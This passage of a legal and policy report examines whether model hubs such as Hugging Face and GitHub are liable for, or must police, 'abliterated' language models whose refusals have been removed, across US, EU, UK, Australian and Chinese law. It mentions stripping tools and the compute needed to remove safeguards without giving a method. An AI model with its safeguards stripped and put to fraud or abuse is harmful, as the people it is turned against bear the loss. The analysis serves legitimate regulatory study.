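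Even if the hub lost its safe harbor protection, the teacher would still have to prove that the hub owed her a duty of care and that hosting the model caused her loss. Courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's deliberate crime, especially when the victim has lost only money. The hub would argue that the man could have stripped a model himself. She might not even be able to show which model wrote the messages.

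### Section 230

The main clause of Section 230, listed in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Dynamis LLP's *Section 230 Under Fire* explains that courts follow *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) in asking whether the defendant is an online service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else provided the content.

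A hub is plainly an online service, because the definition covers anything that gives many users access to a server.

The model also comes from someone other than the hub. Section 230 defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, which here means the person who stripped the model and the company that trained the original. The hub would also count as a provider if it removed the refusals itself, but probably not if it only converted the file to another format.

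Hubs also offer tools that help users make models, which is a harder case. Gorwa and Veale describe AutoTrain, a Hugging Face product that trains a model on any dataset a user uploads, with no programming. In a law review article on AI and Section 230, Cistulli (2026) discusses two tests that courts use in such cases: whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and whether it merely supplied neutral tools. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website lost its protection for questions that made people looking for a room state their sex and sexual orientation, but kept it for a box where users could write what they liked. AutoTrain is more like the box, because the user chooses the training data.

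The teacher's best argument concerns the second question. The scam messages never appeared on the hub, so she can only sue over the weights, and Section 230 doesn't define "information". Her lawyer would say that she is suing the hub for supplying a dangerous tool, not as a publisher. American courts have accepted this kind of argument about physical goods. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California court held that Section 230 didn't protect Amazon from a woman burned by a laptop battery that another company had sold on its site, because her claim concerned Amazon's role in supplying the battery.

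The model file that a hub publishes is also what causes the harm. A court would probably still side with the hub, because the hub could have prevented the harm only by removing or restricting a user's upload, and courts usually treat such decisions as publishing. But a judge who considered model weights a machine could reasonably disagree.

Section 230 has several exceptions. It doesn't limit federal criminal law, so prosecutors could charge a hub that knowingly joined in a fraud. That exception doesn't help the teacher, since courts have generally refused to let private plaintiffs use it in civil suits. Section 230 doesn't limit intellectual property law either, which matters if a developer complains about a stripped copy of its model.

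### Article 6

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) protects a host from liability for information it stores at a user's request if the host has no "actual knowledge" of illegal activity or content. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access. Someone claiming damages, like the teacher, can also defeat the protection by showing that the host knew facts that made the illegality apparent. A host has no general duty to monitor uploads. A court can still order it to remove something, even if it isn't liable for damages.

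All of this depends on whether the hub has anything illegal to know about. The act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or a member country's law, either "in itself or in relation to an activity". The fraud was illegal, but that doesn't make the model illegal, much as using a word processor to commit fraud doesn't make the word processor illegal. The teacher could argue that the model was illegal "in relation to" the fraud, but the act's preamble explains that this phrase covers information that an existing rule makes illegal because of its connection with a crime. The preamble's example is an eyewitness video, which isn't illegal just because it shows an illegal act. So unless a particular law bans the model, the hub has no illegal content to remove.

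Some models are easier to treat as illegal content than others. Gorwa and Veale argue that hosting a model that has memorised illegal material and readily reproduces it is like hosting a compressed file of that material, because otherwise people could freely exchange child abuse images by storing them in models. Lawmakers can also ban a kind of AI system outright. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the AI Act's ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent is now in force. This makes an app built to undress people in photographs much easier to call illegal content than a general stripped language model. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports criticism that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. However, a hub's demonstration page can also be an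 app.

Article 6 also has limits that don't depend on illegal content. In *Russmedia* (2025), a case under the earlier EU law on hosting, an anonymous user posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the website couldn't use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under data protection law. The ruling could matter for models that imitate real people, but it seems less relevant to an abliterated general-purpose model.

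### When the hub runs the model

Now suppose the man typed his requests into a box on the hub's site instead of downloading the model. The hub's own computers would then generate the scam messages.

In the United States, the answer depends on who created a model's messages. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users say, "not for what the platforms themselves generate". The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises the argument of the scholar Shaheen that the law's wording does protect companies that run generative AI, because the output comes from users' prompts. Shaheen thinks this is a bad result and would protect only companies that take steps to prevent harm.

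A hub is in a better position than OpenAI would be, since it didn't train the model and someone else removed the refusals. It could argue that it only supplied computing power. But it may have made the model available to run without anyone asking. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that Hugging Face switched on boxes for running public models by default, though owners could change the settings. The paper suggests that Hugging Face might therefore count as both provider and deployer of some image systems under the AI Act. Spaces are somewhat different, because a user builds the app and may pay Hugging Face by the hour for the hardware.

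Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* that whoever deploys the technology is generally liable. The deployer might then have a claim against the model's developer. A hub that had to pay the teacher could try to recover the money from the uploader, but a hobbyist using a pseudonym would probably be hard to find and wouldn't have $40,000.

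A missing safety feature may also count against the hub. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the legal scholar Jess Miers finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately got around its "reasonable safeguards". The model the man used had no safeguards left to get around. To use this defence, a hub would have to put its own filter around the model. Reason also cites the law professor Eric Goldman, who suggests that courts may treat a model and its user as joint creators, a status with no clear precedent.

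The EU rules are no clearer. Article 6 covers information that a user provides, and the preamble excludes information that comes from the host itself. The man provided the prompt and another user provided the weights, but neither wrote the messages. The hub could argue that it processed everything automatically and that the preamble allows "merely technical and automatic processing". A court might answer that a company running the model has too much control over it to count as a neutral host.

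Even so, the act applies separately to each service a company provides, so a hub could be liable for running a model but still protected for storing its file.

### Rankings and recommendations

The man might have found the model at the top of the hub's trending list. American appeals courts disagree about whether a website loses its protection when it recommends a user's post.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. An appeals court let her mother's claims over the recommendations go ahead. Citing the Supreme Court's ruling in *Moody*, it reasoned that if a feed is the company's own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect it, because the law covers only other people's speech. Another appeals court ruled the opposite way in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025),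 a suit by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer, but the court held that Section 230 blocked her claims because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them.

The wording of Section 230 gives some support to the second view. Its definition of an online service includes companies whose tools "pick, choose" or "organize" content, so Congress evidently expected protected services to do some sorting.

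A trending list is also less personal than TikTok's feed, because it shows every visitor roughly the same models, ranked largely by what other people are doing. The *Anderson* court suggested that TikTok might have been more like a mere repository if the girl had found the video by searching for it. So the hub would be safest from liability if the man had searched for "abliterated", and less safe if it had suggested the model to him based on his previous downloads.

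In the EU, automatic indexing, search and personalised recommendations aren't enough to show that a host knew about a particular illegal item. Deliberate promotion is riskier. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a site can lose its protection from liability if it helps sellers by promoting their offers or improving how the offers are presented. A Hugging Face employee's post recommending a particular stripped model would be closer to this kind of help than the trending list is.

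Bouchaud and Semenzin accuse Hugging Face of helping users compare, test and improve tools that digitally undress people. The accusation suggests that the company does more than store files, but users make many of the comparisons on such a site themselves. The researchers say they draw no legal conclusions.

### When the hub ignores a warning

If the teacher's nephew had warned the hub a month earlier that criminals were using this model for investment fraud, and nobody had replied, she would have a much more sympathetic case, but in the United States the warning would probably make little legal difference. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on them. Zeran received many angry calls and complained to AOL several times. The court held that Section 230 protected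 AOL even after it knew about the posts, because otherwise anyone could get a post removed by complaining about it.

A hub may, however, be liable for breaking a promise to remove a model. In *Barnes*, a woman's former boyfriend put up fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude pictures, and she said that a Yahoo employee had promised to deal with them. The court rejected her claim that Yahoo had been negligent but let her pursue a claim over the broken promise. A hub that told the nephew it would remove the model and then forgot would therefore be worse off than one that never answered, which unfortunately gives hubs a reason not to answer.

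In the EU, a warning about illegal content can affect a host's liability if it is specific enough. *Article 16*, an online guide to the Digital Services Act's rules on complaints, explains that a valid notice gives the host actual knowledge of the illegal item. The notice has to identify the item and explain why it is illegal, clearly enough that a careful host can see the problem without detailed legal research. General awareness that users store illegal material on the site doesn't count as actual knowledge.

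Hugging Face received several public warnings about image tools in July 2026. A letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited AI Forensics' audit of nearly 500 Spaces. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and a police reporting service. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission said it was examining the findings. Statistics about hundreds of apps may lead a regulator to investigate, but they wouldn't by themselves give the company actual knowledge of any particular app. A list of links with an explanation of what each app does would probably give it that knowledge.

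The nephew's warning identifies the model precisely, but it still fails because it describes a crime that people commit with a lawful file. If he had reported that the model's page also offered stolen bank details, the hub would have had to remove them quickly or lose its protection from liability for them.

### Encouraging misuse

Neither system protects a company that sets out to help people break the law. The best-known US rule comes from a copyright case, *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), about free programs that people used mainly to share music and films illegally. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's rule, which applies to anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The companies behind the programs had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing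 service, and hadn't tried to filter out illegal files. The court said the failure to filter wouldn't have been enough on its own to make them liable.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made these claims harder to win. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports a 9–0 decision for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that knowing about customers' infringement is no longer enough to make a company liable. The company must have intended the infringement, either by inducing it or by providing a service "tailored to that infringement". Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* says the ruling could also affect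 generative AI services.

The teacher's case isn't about copyright, but the court has ruled similarly on aiding other wrongs. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack by hosting the Islamic State's posts and recommending them with the same algorithm they used for everything else. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers who sold to traffickers. Under these rulings, a hub that treats a fraudster like its other users faces little legal risk. The risk would be much greater if the hub created a category called "models for scams" or advertised its lack of rules on a crime forum.

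European law is much the same. A host loses its protection if it deliberately works with a user to break the law, for instance by making clear that its service exists for that purpose. According to the preamble, letting users stay anonymous isn't by itself a sign of such cooperation.

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright claims, so it wouldn't protect a hub if Meta complained that an abliterated Llama infringed its copyright. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) describes the separate safe harbor for copyright, which requires hosts to have a complaints procedure and take down infringing material. After *Cox*, a hub that ignored Meta's complaint would be less likely to be liable for its users' infringement. But Meta could argue that the hub itself infringed by distributing the file, if copyright protects weights at all.

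### Is a model a product?

Product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. American courts have only begun to apply it to chatbots. The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Florida case about a teenager's suicide. The judge declined to decide that a chatbot's output is speech. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not where it concerned the ideas the app expressed. She also let a claim go ahead against Google as a component supplier, because Google's model allegedly powered the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains an early decision by one trial judge.

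If other courts agree that a model can be a component, the developers of stock models have more reason to worry than hubs do, because a hub that gives away someone else's file isn't obviously a seller. The teacher would have a further problem because American product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a customer's own computer or over the internet. But under the preamble, source code alone counts as information and not a product, and it's unclear which of the two a bare file of weights would be.

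The directive wouldn't help the teacher either, because it doesn't cover money lost to fraud. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A parent whose child suffered a psychological injury after months with a role-play model might have a claim, as might someone whose family photographs were deleted by a faulty AI agent. Both would have to prove that the model was defective, which would be difficult if its page had said it had no limits.

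| Who | Position under the revised directive |
|---|---|
| Developer of the stock model | Can be liable as manufacturer, but probably not for a defect that someone else's changes introduced |
| Hobbyist who strips it and shares it free | Exempt if the model counts as open-source software and there is no commercial activity |
| Company that strips it and sells access | Can be liable as manufacturer, because it substantially changed the product |
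| Hub that only stores it | Probably not liable |
| Hub that sells access to it under its own name | May be liable as manufacturer |

The open-source exemption covers software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. But a model whose licence restricts how people use it may not be open source in the directive's sense, which requires that anyone can freely use, modify and share it. An activity can also be commercial without anyone charging money, so a hobbyist who required users to give an email address to download a model, then used the addresses for marketing, might be engaged in a commercial activity.

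A separate rule for online platforms applies only to sites where consumers can buy from traders, and only if the site presents the product so that an ordinary customer would think the site itself, or someone under its control, was supplying it. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU within a month of the victim's request. The rule is very unlikely to cover a free download from a pseudonymous account on a page that shows the account's name.

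### Removing too much or not looking

The usual argument against making hosts liable is that they would remove too much. A hub earns almost nothing from one hobbyist's model. If keeping the model carried a 1% risk of a $100,000 judgment, the expected cost would be $1,000, and the hub would delete it. If the hub treated every such model the same way, it would delete 99 harmless ones for each one that would have led to a judgment. Uploaders rarely sue over a removal, so the hub would have little reason to be careful.

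The Digital Services Act tries to limit excessive removal by requiring hosts to consider users' freedom of expression when they take content down. Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024) describes the complaint system as an attempt to balance that freedom against the removal of illegal content. The system works best when a moderator can see what is wrong. A moderator who receives a complaint about a stripped model has to guess what people will do with it, and the easiest way to resolve the doubt is to delete the model.

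A drawback of immunity is that it protects hubs whether or not they moderate. Congress passed Section 230 partly to encourage moderation, because an earlier court ruling had exposed websites that screened posts to more liability than websites that didn't. The law therefore protects a site that removes objectionable material in good faith. But it gives the same protection to a site that never looks, and to a hub that finds a dangerous model and leaves it up.

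In the EU, checking what users upload can put a hub at a disadvantage. A host doesn't lose its liability protection merely because it investigates uploads, but anything illegal it finds counts as actual knowledge. A hub that tested its most popular image models would have to act on anything illegal it found, while one that didn't test them could wait for complaints. This matters less for general safety-stripped models, because testing would mostly find lawful models that answer harmful questions.

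Some scholars, including Shaheen, would make the protection harder to keep. In *To Host or Not to Host*, van de Kerkhof argues for narrowing the EU exemption, which seems to be widening even though hosts now have sophisticated moderation systems. That reasoning fits Facebook better than Hugging Face, which still relies heavily on user complaints for moderation. A strict rule would also be easier for Nvidia to bear, if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, than for a small competitor with no legal department.

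The case for more liability is strongest where a hub runs the model. The hub can see that people are misusing it and add a filter or switch it off, without taking the file away from anyone. A hub that only stores the model knows much less about how it is used and has fewer choices, so it is more likely to remove models needlessly. Making hubs liable only for what they run would be a reasonable compromise, but it wouldn't help the teacher in the original case, because the man who defrauded her ran the model at home.

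## What duties do online safety and AI laws place on hubs?

Hubs must act on certain kinds of illegal material, above all sexual material involving children. None of the main online safety or AI laws in Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union or the United States requires a hub to check that its models refuse harmful requests. Australia comes closest, because it regulates model hubs as a category and requires them to make uploaders reduce the risk that people will use a model to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Read strictly, this requirement could cover a general safety-stripped model.

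Safe harbors determine whether a hub has to compensate somebody. The laws in this section impose duties that a hub must meet in advance, and a regulator can fine it for lacking a complaints process even if nobody has sued.

### Australia's standard for hubs

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect on 22 December 2024. It calls a hub a "model distribution platform", meaning a service that lets users upload machine learning models and has making models available as one of its purposes. Foreign companies have to comply as far as they serve people in Australia.

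The standard covers two groups of material. Class 1A consists of child sexual exploitation material, including material about fictional children, as well as pro-terror material and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B consists of less extreme crime and violence, and material about illegal drugs, including detailed instructions that have no educational or other justification. Both groups include text and AI-generated content.

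A hub's terms must forbid using the site for any of this material, but its duties about the models themselves cover only child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Pro-terror material includes instructions for a terrorist act, but not content that is reasonably part of public debate, entertainment or satire.

For those two kinds of material, the hub must require each uploader to have taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people will generate them with the model. If it learns that an uploader hasn't done this, it must enforce its terms, and in court it would have to produce evidence of what it did. If it learns that someone in Australia has used a model to generate such material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model, even if nobody broke its terms.

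The hub must also provide a tool for reports and complaints, acknowledge each one, investigate it unless it is frivolous, and tell the person the outcome. Users can report material made with a model from the hub, even if the material isn't on the site. In theory this lets a hub find out about private misuse, but a person who makes illegal material at home is unlikely to report it.

Other duties in the standard apply to websites that generate high-impact material, such as pornography or child abuse images, but not to hubs.

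| Duty | Hubs | Websites that generate high-impact material |
|---|---|---|
| Make uploaders reduce the risk of misuse | Yes | No |
| Deter and disrupt misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Receive and investigate reports | Yes | Yes |
| Detect known child abuse images and terrorist material | No | Yes, where feasible |
| Prevent illegal outputs and test models regularly | No | Yes |
| Employ enough trained safety staff | No | Yes |

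A hub stays in the first column even if it lets visitors run models on its site. Hugging Face therefore doesn't have to regularly test the models in its Spaces, although a company that offered the same image generator on its own website might.

The duty to deter and disrupt misuse is vaguer than the others. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) suggests blocking certain search terms, warning users who break the rules, and stopping banned users from opening new accounts. A hub must use detection technology where appropriate, which depends partly on how accurate the technology is.

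### What eSafety dropped

The draft standard was stricter. According to eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024), some of those consulted said parts of the draft were disproportionate and infeasible for hubs. eSafety removed the duties to maintain a safety staff, invest in new safety technology, assess safety features before major changes to the site, refer unresolved complaints to the regulator, and tell users about the regulator.

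It also changed what a hub must include in a compliance report if eSafety requests one. The draft would have required the hub to count every model that it could reasonably foresee people using to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. eSafety accepted that hubs couldn't identify those models, and the final version requires only the number of models that the hub has found in breach of its terms.

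The draft's test would have covered nearly all stripped models, because anyone can foresee that somebody will misuse a general-purpose model that refuses nothing. It would also have covered many stock models. Under the final standard, a hub that never looks for misuse can report none, although it would still have to show that it was deterring misuse.

### Penalties and the later code

The maximum penalty for a company is A$49.5 million for each breach. The law sets a base maximum of 30,000 penalty units, each worth A$330 in December 2025, and multiplies it by five for corporations. eSafety can go to court as soon as a company breaches the standard, but according to its guidance, it generally targets systemic failures rather than isolated incidents.

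eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) adds much lighter duties for pornography and self-harm material. A hub has to tell its customers to obey Australian content laws, and the wording it already has may be enough. It must take proportionate action against customers who don't, starting with something as mild as a warning. An email address or web form satisfies the rule on contacting the hub. The hub also has to link to information about eSafety and answer the regulator's letters promptly. If it breaches the code, eSafety may first direct it to comply, and can seek a penalty only if it ignores the direction.

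So in Australia, a hub can offer a role-play model for adults without checking anyone's age, but it has to act if it learns that people are using the model to write sexual text about children.

### Hugging Face's new clause

In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings about the standard. Australians had downloaded models from hubs like Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children and abuse survivors. eSafety compared hubs to app stores and called them "gatekeepers".

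ConductAtlas quotes the new clause, which directs users to take "appropriate steps" before uploading anything, "particularly any ML Artifacts". ConductAtlas labels it as a rule for Australian users, but the quoted sentence isn't limited to them, and eSafety says it binds all account holders. The policy is still dated 10 April 2025, so Hugging Face may have added the clause without updating the date, or added it months before eSafety announced it.

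Suppose a hobbyist abliterates one of Alibaba's Qwen models and uploads it to Hugging Face, describing it only as a model that refuses nothing. The model will probably write sexual stories about fictional children if asked. The hobbyist has taken no steps to reduce that risk and has removed a precaution that Alibaba took. On a strict reading, this breaks the clause, and once Hugging Face knows, the standard requires it to respond.

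However, the standard is flexible about what counts as "appropriate". It depends on how serious the material is, whether the step is proportionate to the risk, and how large the service is. Hugging Face could decide that a login requirement and a warning are enough for a language model that nobody is known to have misused. An uploader could also keep a model's refusals about children and terrorism and remove the rest. Abliteration.ai already does something like this, but selective removal is harder for a beginner using an automatic tool.

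eSafety's announcement mentions nudification models but not stripped language models, so it doesn't show which reading the regulator prefers. The strict one would affect most of the 12,000 or so uncensored repositories on Hugging Face. It would also affect stock models that never had any safety training, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, whose developer is a well-known company.

### Has anyone enforced it?

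There is little public evidence that Hugging Face has enforced the clause. The best-documented test of the company's enforcement came in July 2025, after the standard took effect but before eSafety announced the new terms. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, including one that used a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up, including one for making videos of the same actress. It didn't ban the accounts that had uploaded most of the models.

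AI Forensics ran its tests in June 2026, after the change. The results suggest that the uploaders of popular image editors hadn't done much to prevent abuse. But the clause covers only children and terrorism, and the results don't show that anyone broke it.

eSafety's own enforcement has concentrated on nudification services. In September 2025 it warned a British company that ran three of them, with about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and the company later withdrew them from the country. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company* dates the announcement to 27 November, the same one that covered Hugging Face. eSafety acted against another nudification service two months after the later codes began. It doesn't appear to have sought a penalty from any hub.

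### The argument with GitHub

eSafety also wrote to GitHub, and in June 2026 it released emails from the previous year. In May 2025 it told GitHub that the site was a model distribution platform and was probably breaking the standard, because its terms didn't require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse. It also asked about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people had reportedly used to make child sexual abuse material. GitHub might have removed the original, eSafety wrote, but the same model or something very close to it was still available.

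GitHub replied that it wasn't designed for distributing models. It blocks ordinary files over 100 megabytes, and its separate system for large files has a limit of two to five gigabytes. It offers developers a small selection of models, but users can't add to it or turn off the filters. GitHub also argued that it couldn't detect misuse of models it didn't run.

eSafety wasn't persuaded. Distributing models only has to be one of a site's purposes, it answered, and a site that is "ill-suited" to uploading models may still allow it. Users can split a model into several files or use the large-file system. Many uncensored language models are small enough for that, especially after compression, so eSafety seems right on this point.

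The regulator also argued, more broadly, that "models" in the standard includes supporting code, scripts and documentation, as well as code for using a model stored elsewhere. If so, the standard could apply to Heretic, the free stripping tool, and to the hundreds of GitHub projects that run on uncensored models. Their authors would have to take steps against misuse even though they hadn't uploaded any weights. The released emails don't show how the dispute ended.

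GitHub bans AI projects whose purpose is to make child abuse material or violent extremist propaganda. The Australian standard also requires precautions from someone who uploads a general-purpose model with no harmful purpose.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 probably covers model hubs, though it doesn't mention them. It applies to services where users can come across what other users have uploaded, and it defines content to include "data of any description". In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, said the act applies to services where users make their own chatbots available to others.

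A hub covered by the act must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it, remove it quickly once aware of it, and handle complaints. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Services that allow pornography and that children are likely to use must also have strong age checks for it, but text-only pornography is exempt. On a hub, this requirement would affect the sample pictures on a model's page more than a role-play language model.

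It is less clear that a file of weights can itself be illegal content. The act's test refers to "words, images, speech or sounds", and weights are none of these until someone runs the model. Other criminal laws might still apply to an uploader. The Fraud Act 2006, for example, makes it a crime to supply a program knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud. This might cover a model trained and advertised for writing scam messages. It probably wouldn't cover a general safety-stripped model, unless the uploader intended people to commit fraud with it.

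The government proposed a more specific offence in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence would cover AI models and other programs. The bill would protect a host that didn't know what a user had uploaded, as long as the host removed the tool promptly after finding out. In November 2025 the government also proposed letting approved organisations test whether models can produce such images, because the testers could otherwise be committing a crime. Parliament was still considering the bill at the end of 2025, so a hub should check the final wording, and whether the offence is in force, before relying on these details.

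The offence depends on what someone made the tool for. An image model fine-tuned on abuse images would clearly qualify, but a general image model would not qualify just because it could produce such images. An abliterated language model is even less likely to qualify, because it produces text, not images.

### Notices in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, every hub that serves EU users must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. It must confirm that it received each report, decide on it carefully and without undue delay, and tell the sender what it decided. If it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must tell the authorities.

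The act also requires a hub to give the uploader a specific reason when it removes a model, or makes it harder to find, because the model is illegal or breaks the hub's terms. If Hugging Face took an abliterated model off its trending list for breaking a rule, it would normally have to say which one. That would be awkward because the company has no written rule on stripped models, though it could cite its general power to moderate other types of content.

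Platforms that aren't small businesses must also offer a free internal complaints process, give priority to reports from officially recognised experts, and suspend users who often post clearly illegal content. Uploaders can take a dispute to a certified outside body, and ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's policy mentions this option. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

Only the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have to assess wider risks such as effects on public security or children. That duty could cover general safety-stripped models, because it isn't limited to individual pieces of illegal content. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, so it probably falls below that threshold, although the EU count also includes visitors without accounts.

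### Who answers for a stripped model under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, usually the company that develops the model and releases it under its own name. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025.

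Abliteration falls far short of this. Anthropic needed about 2,200 hours of processor time to strip GLM-5.3, one of the largest open-weight models. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is close to the maximum for a common data-centre chip, the total would be 2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or about 7.9 × 10²¹ operations.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Stripping GLM-5.3 (generous estimate) | 7.9 × 10²¹ |
| A third of the training for the smallest models that normally count as general-purpose | 3.3 × 10²² |
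| A third of the training at which the act presumes a "systemic risk" | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Stripping GLM-5.3 would use only about a quarter of the computing power needed to make someone a provider, even if it were the smallest general-purpose model the guidelines normally cover. Reaching the threshold would take about 9,300 hours and cost roughly $18,500 at the price Anthropic paid. For a model at the systemic-risk level, it would cost about $1.85 million. A hobbyist who removed every refusal would therefore not become a provider, but a company that retrained a model heavily on medical records could.

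The threshold makes sense for the act's basic duties, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. A hobbyist who edits a few weights has very little to document. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because removing safeguards is among the changes to a model that need the least computing power. Even if the hobbyist became a provider, the act wouldn't necessarily require them to restore the refusals, because only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks.

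A hub doesn't become a model's provider by storing the file. In an example from the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. The act's duties for distributors concern AI systems, and according to its preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. This reasoning doesn't cover a hub that builds an app around a model and offers it under its own name.

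The EU added a ban on nudification tools to the AI Act in 2026 and gave companies until 2 December to comply, so it has only just begun to apply. The ban is on the act's list of prohibited practices, which carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It applies more clearly to image-editing apps on a hub than to stored weights. In a June 2025 vote on revising the EU's child protection rules, the European Parliament supported a separate criminal ban on AI systems designed for child sexual abuse.

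### Proposals in the United States

No US federal law sets out duties for model hubs. The closest is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, after a valid request from the person in it. A woman could use it to have a fake sample picture of herself taken off a model's page, but not to have the model that produced the picture removed.

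NCITE's demonstration of abliterated models to House members in April 2026 hasn't led to a federal duty for hubs, and two of the most relevant bills date from 2025. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to report every year on how terrorists use generative AI. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI products. As introduced, it could make a company that deploys a model liable as its developer if the company had substantially modified the model without permission. This might affect businesses that strip models and sell access to them, but it applies less clearly to a hub that stores other people's files.

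A bill requiring hubs to remove models that don't refuse requests would also face a First Amendment challenge, but one about child abuse images would be much easier to defend.

### Illegal content, not missing refusals

These laws cover specific illegal content and tools made to produce it. A hub could comply with all of them, unless the Australian standard is read strictly, and still host thousands of general-purpose safety-stripped models. The laws also do little to address hacking and fraud, which are among the main worries about such models. Most of the legislation deals with sexual images and children, where victims are easier to identify and lawmakers agree on what to ban.

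A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 regulates refusals directly. It requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to test their models on at least 500 questions that should be refused, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. On another set of at least 500 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%. The standard is meant for companies that run AI services, so it doesn't determine what a hub may store.

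A rule like this is easier to check than the Australian duty to take "appropriate steps", but someone has to choose the test questions. The Chinese standard's list of risks includes terrorism and pornography, but also inciting subversion of the state and undermining national unity. A hub that applied the same test to its uploads would probably have to remove R1 1776 for answering questions about Taiwan.
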